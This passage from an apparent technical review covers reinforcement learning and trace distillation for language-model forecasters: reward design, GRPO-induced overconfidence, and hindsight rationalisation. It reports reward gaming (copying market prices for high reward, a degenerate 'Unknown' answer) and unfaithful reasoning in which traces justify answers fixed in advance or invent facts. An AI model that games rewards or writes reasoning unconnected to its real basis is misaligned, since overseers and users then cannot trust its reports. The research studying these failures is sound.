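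### Reducing the influence of luck

The most obvious remedy is to use many events, but it takes hundreds of them. Suppose that every event has a true probability of 50%, and one forecaster is always off by ten points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. On a single event, this forecaster has a 50% chance of beating the correct forecast. MacKay calculates that the chance is still 16% over 100 events and 2% over 400. PostTime has 4,587 training examples, but far fewer will involve any one kind of argument, such as the claim that a production cut will raise prices.

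Levy measured how much random outcomes can disrupt training. He used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on word problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the model saw only a 0 or a 100 drawn at random, with the original answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. After 512 examples, this model gave the original answer about 65% of the time, compared with 75% for a model trained on the actual answers and about 67.5% for one rewarded only for using the right format. Training on single random outcomes was therefore no better than rewarding format alone. The result also varied considerably with the random draws. In October 2026, Levy added that later research had found a flaw in the training method that harms calibration, which weakens the outcome-based results.

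Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that market prices are better training targets than outcomes when there are few similar events, and that outcomes are better when there are many. For events with a true probability of 60%, the average of 100 outcomes is typically off by about five percentage points. A market price that is always five points too high would be about as accurate. With more than 100 events, outcomes would be the better target. It would also be hard for a model trained only on prices to do better than the market.

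However, using more events does not correct the shift from keeping only the best forecast. The average in the earlier example would be 75% even with an unlimited number of events. Keeping several traces per event reduces the shift, and keeping the best three of five shifts the average less than half as much as keeping the best one. Generating more traces but still keeping only one makes the shift larger, so choosing one from sixteen is worse than choosing one from five. PostTime's students also did better with three traces per example than with one, though they had more text to learn from.

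A strong baseline prevents traces from passing just because they corrected an obvious mistake. If the baseline is 50% for an event with a true probability of 90%, almost any trace that raises the forecast will pass, whatever its reasoning. But a better baseline also leaves less for a skilled trace to improve. If the baseline were already the true probability, any trace that beat it would have been lucky. A developer with a strong baseline should therefore put less trust in each success and include many examples that leave the forecast unchanged, as PostTime does with its fallback examples.

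Limiting how extreme forecasts can be addresses the shift directly. A developer can use a cap like the one in Halawi and colleagues' system, or stop training early, which Lee, Yang and colleagues suggest because models trained on outcomes may drift towards 0% and 100%. A developer can also base the reward on the size of a proper score, not only on how the forecasts rank. PostTime doesn't limit how far a kept forecast may be from the base forecast, but averaging the two before training would be easy to try.

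A cap on how far a trace's forecast can be from the crowd's also removes traces for which a large difference is justified. If the crowd's forecast is 60% and the news justifies 90%, a 15-point cap discards a trace that correctly arrives at 90%.

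## Outcomes as rewards in reinforcement learning

PostTime's filter checks each trace once, after a teacher has written it. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes the traces itself, and the developer uses the outcome only to calculate a score, called the reward, for each forecast. Training makes traces with high rewards more likely and traces with low rewards less likely. The updated model then writes new traces, and the cycle repeats. The developer doesn't need a teacher, and the outcome never appears in text the model learns to write. The reward can also reflect the size of an error, whereas a filter only passes or fails each trace.

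### Comparing attempts at the same question

Most forecasting systems of this kind use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method that Kim and colleagues used in mathematics. For each question, the model writes a group of G responses, usually between 4 and 16. If response i receives the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

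where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it for a response with a negative one. Larger advantages produce larger changes, up to a limit that keeps training stable.

Subtracting the mean reward adjusts for differences in difficulty between questions. If a surprise makes all the forecasts for a question score badly, training still favours the least bad one. But luck affects which forecast scores best, just as it affects which traces pass a filter. If all the responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

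### The Brier score as a reward

For a yes-or-no event, the obvious reward is the negative Brier score, −(p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used this reward to train the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). Three of these researchers had earlier trained the same model on ranked pairs of forecasts, using only the order within each pair.

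The model read news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and gave a probability. A response without a readable probability received −1, the worst possible reward. The first training set had 10,000 questions from Polymarket, and a second added roughly 100,000 software-generated questions. The table shows results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions for models trained on the larger set. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. ReMax is a related method that subtracts a baseline from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

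| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B), before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed a little over a third of the gap between the model and the market. Only the ReMax system beat o1 by a statistically significant margin, and it had the advantage of combining seven forecasts per question. In a simulation that bet on every question, it made a $52 profit on $433 of bets. Nearly all of the profit came from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%.

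Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. Each pass rewards the model again for assigning a higher probability to what happened, so its weights can encode particular outcomes even though no trace contains them.

The reward depends only on the final number, so it does nothing to maintain the quality of the text. Some models began to switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence or write fragments of gibberish. The group added penalties for such text and for missing explanations, which made the problem less common but did not remove it.

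### Why dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

A more serious problem in the same experiments was that standard GRPO, without safeguards, produced a model that put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. For a question on whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with Emmanuel Macron, the model's output described this as very unlikely and gave a probability of 0.000. When the researchers removed the division by the standard deviation, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme.

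In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) isolated the cause by simulating 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. They trained a minimal model that only chose a probability p between 1% and 99% for each category. The reward was the log score (the negative of the cross-entropy loss), which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not.

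Standard GRPO drove the forecast to 99% for every category with a true probability above one half and to 1% for every category below it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. The two versions were on the correct side of 50% equally often, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

To see how the division does this, suppose forecasts are scored with the Brier score, an event has a true probability of 70%, and a group contains two forecasts of 70% and two of 90%.

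| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 |
| Reward for 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 |
| Lead of 90% over 70% | +0.08 | −0.32 |
| Lead after dividing by the standard deviation | +2 | −2 |

Without the division, the average lead of the 90% forecast is 0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.32 = −0.04, so training favours the correct forecast of 70%. The division in effect turns a proper score into a ranking by closeness to the outcome. A win and a loss then count the same, and the average lead becomes 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.8, so training favours the overconfident forecast because it wins more often.

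Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive a general formula for large groups. Let qₖ be the true probability of outcome k, and let σₖ be the standard deviation of the model's rewards when that outcome occurs. The division makes training aim for probabilities proportional to

qₖ ÷ (σₖ + ε)

In the example, σ is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not. The target is therefore 17.5 ÷ (17.5 + 1.875), or about 90%, instead of 70%.

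The target also moves as the model learns. If the forecasts cluster tightly around p, the ratio of the two standard deviations is about p ÷ (1 − p) for both the Brier score and the log score. The target odds are then the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. For an event with a true probability of 70%, training pushes a model that correctly forecasts 70% towards 84%, and once it forecasts 84%, towards 93%. The forecast stops rising only at the highest probability the model can state, which matches what Bereket and Leskovec observed.

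They found the same effect in a real task. Qwen3-4B had to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly change a particular pattern of gene activity in human cells. On experiments with genes it had not seen in training, its calibration error was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division. They evaluated standard GRPO late in training to see where it ended up, although its validation scores had started to fall early on. Stopping earlier would probably have limited the damage.

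With three or more possible outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues found that it made their forecasts too extreme. It significantly worsened both the Brier score and the log score but hardly changed how often the outcome given the highest probability occurred.

### PostTime's reward for improving a forecast

PostTime adds GRPO after supervised fine-tuning, with four responses per prompt. (Time-R1 follows the same order, and its warm-up on hindsight rationales lowered the final error.) Liu and colleagues first considered a reward based on mean absolute error (MAE) that other developers had used:

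R = exp(−MAE ÷ 10)

This reward depends on the units of the series. Two gasoline forecasts that are off by 3 and 11 cents receive almost the same reward, 0.997 and 0.989. Two lithium forecasts that are off by 1,000 and 3,000 yuan a tonne both receive practically zero. PostTime instead measures each forecast against the base forecast:

R = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − MAE of the revision ÷ MAE of the base forecast), limited to between 0 and 1

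A forecast that ties with the base forecast receives 0.5. If the base forecast is off by 8 cents, the two gasoline forecasts receive 0.81 and 0.31. During training, 4.7% of groups had nearly identical rewards under this scheme, compared with 28% under the exponential one. The model therefore learned from more of the examples.

The next table shows how reinforcement learning changed the results of supervised fine-tuning.

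| Student and series | nMAE before | nMAE after | nMSE before | nMSE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, familiar | 0.739 | 0.738 | 0.650 | 0.638 |
| Gemma-3-4B, unfamiliar | 0.772 | 0.746 | 0.623 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3-4B, familiar | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.739 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-4B, unfamiliar | 0.766 | 0.745 | 0.634 | 0.609 |

Reinforcement learning improved all eight figures, but the gains for Gemma-3-4B were small compared with those from fine-tuning on filtered traces. It mattered more for Qwen3-4B, whose nMSE on familiar series fell below the base forecast's 0.729. It also reduced the share of forecasts that Gemma-3-4B left unchanged on unfamiliar series from 23.1% to 17.5%.

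Liu and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a model trained with the exponential reward, so it is unknown whether their reward produces better forecasts. Measuring improvement over the base forecast may also matter less than it seems, because PostTime uses the standard GRPO formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. All four responses to a prompt share the same base forecast, so its error scales their rewards equally and almost cancels out in the division. A reward of −MAE would give nearly the same advantages, except when a revision has more than twice the base forecast's error and its reward is cut off at zero.

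The group did not test PostTime without the division, and removing it might not help. The overconfidence result concerns probabilities, whereas PostTime forecasts prices and search volumes. With absolute error, the difference between two forecasts' errors is the same size wherever the outcome falls, unless it falls between them, so the division has less to distort.

Without the division, the base forecast's error would no longer cancel out, which could create a different problem by making the reward favor a forecast with a higher expected error. Suppose the base forecast for gasoline is $2.10 and the price has a 60% chance of being $2.00 and a 40% chance of being $2.12. A forecast of $2.00 has an expected error of 4.8 cents, compared with 7.2 cents for $2.12. But its expected reward is 0.60, compared with 0.64 for $2.12, because the reward counts errors more heavily when the base forecast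 was nearly right. A developer who removed the division would probably need to change the reward as well.

### Log scores and open-ended answers

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with the log score and without the division. They generated 5,120 yes-or-no training questions from news articles and had another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, look up the outcomes in later sources. The table gives Brier scores on two test sets, with calibration errors in brackets.

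| Model | 293 Metaculus questions | 500 generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 0.247 (0.218) | 0.243 (0.173) |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 (0.229) | 0.248 (0.186) |
| Qwen3-32B, after training | 0.179 (0.104) | 0.198 (0.060) |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 (0.191) | 0.226 (0.170) |

The trained model beat one with seven times as many parameters. Before training, however, its log score on both test sets was worse than that of a forecaster who always answers 50%, mostly because it was poorly calibrated. As with the earlier training on ranked pairs, a simple correction to the untrained model's probabilities might have achieved a good part of the gain.

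In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster-8B mainly on questions with many possible answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. They chose such questions to make it harder for faulty reasoning to earn a reward by luck, and generated about 52,000 of them from news articles. The model gives its best answer and a probability, q, that it is right. A second language model checks whether the answer matches the correct one.

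The group adapted the Brier score to this format. An answer given with probability q earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is correct and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has probability π of being right, reporting q = π maximizes the expected reward, which is then π². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns at most 0.01 on average, and less if the model misjudges its chances. Answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero always earns 0. A model trained with this reward gave that answer to about 40% of questions.

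Adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer fixed this. The expected reward for the 10% guess rises to 0.11, and stating an honest probability still maximizes the expected reward because the added 1 does not depend on q. "Unknown" then made up only about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved. Rewarding accuracy alone provided no incentive for honest probabilities, and the model's average adapted Brier score fell below zero.

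On 302 questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 15 times as many parameters. OpenForecaster-8B's training data needed careful cleaning because more than 40% of the questions chosen for it contained the answer. A model trained on uncleaned questions became worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. The ICML 2026 version of the paper, titled *Curating the Future*, presents this cleaning as a central contribution.

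Ye and colleagues later applied the OpenForecaster recipe to another model, GLM-4.5-Air. Its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark and worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another. These scores sum the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so they are higher than ordinary Brier scores. The recipe supplies news articles during training, but in these tests the model had to search for its own, and it searched less than it had before training.

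### Missing information and misreported probabilities

Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, includes the search in the training. The model can search a dated news archive, read articles and run calculations before giving its probabilities. The group trained GLM-4.5-Air this way on 1,028 Polymarket events, using the negative Brier score without the division. All the events took place after the model's release, so its earlier training data could not have included their outcomes.

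AlphaBet produced the following improvements on events from March to May 2026.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-Dojo | 41.6% | 50.5% | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| FutureX | 51.3% | 57.9% | 0.612 | 0.528 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high setting, using the same tools, scored 0.624 and 0.497.

The group divides a forecaster's avoidable error into two parts. The information gap is the error that comes from not finding relevant evidence. The reporting gap is the error that comes from stating a probability other than the one justified by the evidence it found. For example, suppose the full archive would justify a forecast of 80% for half of a set of events and 40% for the other half, but the model does not find the articles that distinguish them. The best forecast it can then make for each event is 60%, but it gives 70%. On the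 ordinary Brier score, the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. They add up to 0.05, the amount by which the model's expected score exceeds that of a perfect reader of the archive.

To see which part had improved, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after training. They then had several models forecast from each set without any tools. These are their Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo:

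| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, after training (AlphaBet) | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every model did better with the articles found after training, so the trained model had learned to find more useful evidence. But the new articles lowered scores (lower is better) by only 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so roughly four fifths of the total improvement came from better use of the evidence. More than half of that advantage remained when neither model had any articles. Much of what the model learned from outcome rewards was therefore to give more sensible probabilities in general,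 which does not require better reasoning about particular news.

### Waiting for outcomes

A program can check a mathematical answer immediately, but the outcome of a forecast may not be known for months. Most of these systems avoid the wait by training on past events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, but much of an existing dataset then becomes unusable for a new model with a later cutoff. Chandak and colleagues note that Alibaba has not published a cutoff for Qwen3, so they tested only on events after its release in April 2025. The *Future-as-Label* tests include forecasts dated from February 2025, before that release, so some of the outcomes could have been in the model's training data.

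AlphaBet makes more use of each outcome by having the model forecast the same event on several dates, with only the news available at the time. This turned the 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. A model trained on one date per event had a Brier score of 0.668 on Forecast-Dojo, compared with 0.626 for the model trained on several. The benefit was largest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, and fell to 0.017 in the last three days. The extra dates give the model different evidence to reason about, but all forecasts for an event share one outcome, so a fluke result affects every one of them.

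Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that waits for outcomes. Every evening it collects 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model searches the web and gives its probabilities, and the system stores its traces. Because the outcomes do not exist yet, the model cannot remember them or find them online. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates negative Brier scores and updates the model with GRPO.

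Over eight days, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters generally became more accurate and better calibrated. The system discarded an average of 36% of questions because it could not find their outcomes in time, as websites published late or events were postponed. Many of these answers would have appeared within days. Training only on next-day questions also gives the model no practice at forecasting weeks ahead, where AlphaBet gained most from its extra dates.

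The models could also look up prices on prediction markets. Han and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but did not measure its effect. Since market prices beat every trained model in the Polymarket experiment, a model could earn high rewards by finding the right price and repeating it instead of forecasting.

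## Using a known answer without teaching the model to rationalise

Reinforcement learning doesn't require showing the model the answer, but it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. On the hardest mathematics problems, a model may write dozens of traces and never reach the right answer, so there is nothing to select or reward. Developers therefore still show answers to teacher models, and in 2026 several groups looked for ways to do this without producing rationalisations.

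### Problems that blind attempts never solve

In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-32B produced no correct trace in 64 attempts for about 13% of hard problems in AIME 2025. Korman found the same limit with Qwen3-0.6B on the number game Countdown, where the model still failed all 32 attempts at 17% of new problems after reinforcement learning had stopped helping. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, however long training lasts.

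Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Didactic to Constructive*, tried reinforcement learning on 417 competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. The trained model solved fewer test problems in repeated attempts than the untrained one. Training directly on human solutions also hurts performance, probably because experts skip steps that a human reader can fill in but a model needs to write out.

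Developers have less reason to show a model the answer in forecasting than in mathematics. Forecasts receive graded scores, so even a group of poor forecasts usually contains one that is better than the rest and can be learned from. An unsolved mathematics problem still has a solution worth learning, but a forecasting example may offer no reason to change the base forecast. In 28% of PostTime's training examples, none of the teacher's traces beat the base forecast, and in many of those cases the context may not have justified a change.

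### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

The simplest repair is to tell the teacher not to reveal the answer. To see whether this makes a trace less dependent on the answer, Peng and colleagues used trajectory anchoring, their measure of how much a visible answer reduces uncertainty about each next token, and two others:

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the trace, leaving out words that were already in the question.
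- Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the model's uncertainty about the answer that disappears when it reads the trace. If this uncertainty falls from 2 bits per token to 0.5, the score is 75%.

The group gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking real requests from chatbot users, each with a finished response, and had it write the reasoning in between. The scores below are on the same scale, and lower scores mean less dependence on the answer.

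| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the request to the response | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the response until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the response slightly reduced word overlap but made the writing process more dependent on the response. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, which they can do only by keeping the bear in mind. That explanation is plausible, but the measures don't establish why dependence rose.

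To train student models, the group had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, write traces for 100,000 requests with the same kinds of instruction. Hiding the response had mixed results. The version with threats raised Qwen3-8B's score on ArenaHard, which tests single requests, from 50.8 to 52.8, but lowered its score on MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations, from 38.2 to 33.0. Hiding the answer can help, since a prompt to derive the answer first recovered most of the lost accuracy in the mathematics experiment by Lee and colleagues.

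### Writing an outline first

Peng and colleagues propose instead that the teacher write an abstract outline before the trace. Each step has one of eight labels, such as "plan", "inference" or "backtrack", and a short description of its purpose. The description might be "calculate the ratio", but not "calculate 0.5". The teacher then writes the full trace from the outline. The answer stays in the teacher's prompt throughout, but the outline gives the teacher something else to follow.

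Models often left out labels or included results in the outline, so the group also fine-tuned a teacher to follow the format. Qwen3-8B, trained on that teacher's traces, scored 59.5 on ArenaHard and 41.2 on MultiChallenge, 6.7 and 8.2 points higher than with the threatening instruction.

The gains over hiding the answer were largest on AIME 2025, at about 10 points, but much of the damage from training remained. Qwen3-8B solved 70.0% of the problems before training, 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-conditioned traces and 44.2% after training on traces from the fine-tuned outline teacher, which therefore recovered only about 30% of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may come from the training requests, which included little competition mathematics, rather than from showing the teacher the answer. The AIME comparison can't separate these causes because it has no answer-blind student.

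A smaller experiment with 16,000 requests did include students trained on answer-blind traces. On ArenaHard, such a student scored 45.2, or 46.7 when the teacher chose the best of three. A student trained on ordinary answer-conditioned traces scored 44.0, and one trained on the fine-tuned outline teacher's traces scored 55.1. So a known answer can help with open-ended requests if the teacher uses it well.

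### Hints only where the teacher gets stuck

HEAL delays the hint. Zhang, Yan and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the teacher and 919 past AIME problems, and built the training data like this:

1. The teacher attempts each problem 30 times without the answer.
2. If fewer than 15 attempts succeed, the teacher makes 30 more with the answer in its prompt.
3. If at most one of the original attempts succeeded, a program takes ten failed traces. In the first third of each, it finds the step where the teacher's uncertainty about the next token rose most sharply, and cuts the trace just before it. The teacher sees the answer and continues from there, 20 times per trace.
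4. A filter discards the most suspicious 20% of the traces from steps 2 and 3.

The filter looks for a step that is itself surprising but leaves the answer almost certain, such as a sudden statement that the reference answer is 36. It divides a measure of each step's surprise by the remaining uncertainty about the answer, then ranks traces by their highest ratio. The student trains first on the answer-blind traces, and later stages add the other two kinds.

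The next table gives the accuracy of one student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.2% |
| Answer-blind traces, with as many attempts as HEAL | 34.2% |
| HEAL | 54.0% |
| HEAL with hints at random points | 50.2% |
| HEAL without step 3 | 42.3% |
| HEAL without the filter | 42.1% |
| HEAL without separate training stages | 43.3% |

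Choosing the point of greatest uncertainty instead of a random one improved the score by about one problem out of 30. The partial traces, the filter and the separate stages each made a bigger difference. HEAL's lead over answer-blind traces was smaller on other tests, such as AIME 2025 (40.4% against 34.8%).

Even without the filter, HEAL's student did better than one trained only on answer-blind traces. Lee and colleagues found that adding answer-conditioned traces for unsolved problems made their model do worse. But their model was already scoring near the top of its test and learned from its own traces, whereas HEAL's student was much weaker than its teacher and had more to gain from hard problems.

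Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 30 traces from each source. It found invalid reasoning or shortcuts in one answer-blind trace, in eight traces from step 3 before filtering, and in three after filtering. Of 30 traces that the filter rejected, 13 were acceptable. These samples are too small to measure the improvement precisely, and the group accepts that some flawed traces remain.

Mendes and colleagues intervene more often but make smaller changes. When they train Qwen3-8B, the model proposes each token of a trace. A copy of the model with an expert's solution in its prompt accepts the token if it gives the token a high enough probability, and otherwise replaces it. When this copy wrote whole traces, it kept mentioning the solution despite instructions not to, and it corrected itself less often.

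The mixed traces can still force a derivation towards a known result. Mendes and colleagues therefore use another copy of the model that sees only a list of the solution's intermediate results, so it tends to jump from one to the next. Training moves the student towards the copy that sees the full solution and away from the copy that sees the list. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, this produced a 10% to 25% increase in the share of problems that models solved at least once in repeated attempts.

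### Testing whether a trace leads to the answer

Korman keeps a hindsight trace only if it leads the student to the right answer. Traces from the inverse model passed this test for 30% of the Countdown problems that the student had never solved. The table shows results on hard problems, which the starting model solved in at most a quarter of its attempts.

| Training on new problems | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 32 |
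|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 64% |
| The model's own correct traces | 13% | 75% |
| More GRPO | 23% | 79% |
| Hindsight traces that passed the test | 19% | 85% |

Hindsight traces made more problems solvable, but GRPO still did better when the model had only one attempt. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, hindsight traces were only slightly better than the model's own correct traces.

Korman suggests this is because a Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which contains much of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is one number. On hard problems, the student reached the right answer from a single hindsight trace 45% of the time in Countdown and 15% in GSM8K. A recorded gasoline price contains even less information about how anyone could have predicted it.

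Korman points out that a trace could easily pass this test by merely repeating the answer. In Countdown, at least, the student's better results on new problems show that it learned something more general from the traces.

*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (October 2026) applies a similar test to ideas instead of whole traces. Its method is for writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The model reads a theorem with a known proof, writes a detailed plan, and condenses the plan into a one-sentence idea. It produces several versions this way, and for each one it tries repeatedly to prove the theorem from the plan and idea, without the known proof. A version scores higher when more attempts succeed and when the proofs are shorter. The method keeps the best version if its score is high enough, and trains the model to predict the idea and plan from the theorem alone.

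The method has no experimental results yet. The paper acknowledges that a high score does not prove that an idea helped, because the model might find a proof without using it. A simple correction would be to subtract from the score the model's success rate when given no idea.

### The same repairs in forecasting

Selecting traces that reach the right answer makes sense in mathematics, where a sound derivation always does. But a sound forecasting trace about an event with a 54% probability should lead the reader to an estimate of about 54%.

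Suppose half of a teacher's hindsight traces weigh the evidence fairly and lead the student to a 54% forecast, while the other half give away the outcome. If a trace passes whenever the student's more likely answer is correct, the fair traces pass 54% of the time and the leaky ones always pass. This test therefore raises the share of leaky traces from 50% to 65%. Requiring the student to be at least 90% sure of the outcome would reject every fair trace.

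Giving the teacher a hint where it is most uncertain has a similar problem. In a mathematics trace, a jump in uncertainty can mean that the teacher's reasoning has gone wrong. In a gasoline trace, the jump might come where the teacher turns from past prices to what OPEC+ will do next, which it ought to be uncertain about. A hint there would replace justified doubt with the outcome. The token-by-token method would do the same, since a copy shown that prices fell would reject the word "rise".

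HEAL's filter could still catch a trace that suddenly states the September price. It would probably miss one that argues for a fall using only facts that support it, because no single step would stand out. An outline can leak the outcome in the same way. "Weigh the end of the driving season" contains no price, but an outline that includes this step and leaves out the OPEC+ cuts reveals the direction. Writing a single outline for all gasoline forecasts could avoid this, because it could not depend on any one outcome.

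Probabilistic anchoring might be more useful in forecasting than in mathematics. A trace written from the August news alone cannot contain information about September beyond what was in that news. Reading it may help a model use the news better, but it cannot remove the uncertainty due to chance. If, averaged over many events, hindsight traces made a model much surer of what happened than forecast-time traces did, the developer would know that the hindsight traces had leaked information about the outcomes.

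A developer could also test an idea on events other than the one that produced it. A teacher might learn from the September case that forecasters should check whether prices already reflect an announced production cut. If this advice improves forecasts of later events, the improvement cannot come from leaking the September price. The test would need many events, since luck affects each score.

The results of Korman and of Mendes and colleagues would also be less useful in forecasting. In Countdown, a program can pick out the one correct answer among 32, but nobody can tell which of 32 forecasts is best until the outcome is known. A forecaster therefore needs a good single forecast or a good average.

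The method in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks easier to adapt, because it uses hindsight to teach warnings instead of arguments. The model lists the likely pitfalls of a task before attempting it. After a failed attempt, a copy of the model is given the attempt and the correct answer, and assigns probabilities to each token of the list. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. When the researchers added this to GRPO, they still trained the reasoning itself only with rewards. The average score of Qwen3.5-4B on three mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to 56.3%. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, every attempt failed in 98% of the groups of attempts, and the extra training raised the final success rate from 0.0% to 60.6%.

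For the gasoline forecast, the copy might favour the warning that OPEC+ could change its plans. Someone could sensibly have written that on 31 August, and it remains good advice even if OPEC+ keeps to its plans next time. The method could still fail when a sound forecast misses by chance, because the copy would look for a mistake that didn't exist.

### What readers can learn from a trace

People read traces to find out why a model gave an answer. A developer may be looking for a hidden fault, and a fuel buyer may be deciding whether to trust a forecast. Both need the reasons in the trace to have influenced the answer.

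Training on rationalisations weakens the connection between a model's reasoning trace and its forecast. The student learns to argue convincingly for whichever forecast it is inclined to make, so a reader can learn little from its traces about how it reached that forecast. The traces may also lack the expressions of doubt that would prompt a reader to check them.

Models can settle on an answer early even without such training. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason, and subtracted the average for questions it later answered "no" from the average for those it later answered "yes". They used this difference to predict the model's answers to new questions.

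The table gives averages over the five models. The prediction score (AUC) is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Prediction score | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Judging statements about sports | 0.910 | 9.4 |
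| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 |

The answer was most predictable on the two tasks where reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The early answers could still change, though. On the anachronisms task, replacing the trace with a misleading one changed more than half of each model's answers.

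Cox and colleagues then added the difference to the models' activity while they wrote, to push them towards the opposite answer. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions. Some traces then contained invented facts that fit the new answer. One model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, in support of a claim about him that it had previously called implausible. Other traces gave correct facts followed by a conclusion that contradicted them, and many were incoherent. Because the push continued while the models wrote their final answers, it may have changed some answers directly rather than through an earlier belief.

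The evidence is much weaker for models trained to reason at length. The group tested only one, GPT-OSS-20B. Its early activity predicted the answer well only for anachronisms, and pushing that activity had a negligible effect, so its answers may depend more on what it writes. Time-R1's forecasts also got worse when Zhou and colleagues reversed the conclusions in its traces, so those forecasts depended at least partly on the text.

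A teacher that writes a forecast-time trace may also choose its forecast first and then write reasoning to justify it. The trace would then be a poor record of how the teacher reached its forecast, but the forecast would still be based on information the student also has, unless the teacher learned the outcome during training.

Cox and colleagues did not train any models on rationalisations, so it is not known whether such training makes models settle on answers earlier. A developer could test this by training one student model on hindsight rationales and another on forecast-time traces, then measuring how well each model's internal activations before it writes a trace predict whether it will raise or lower the base forecast.
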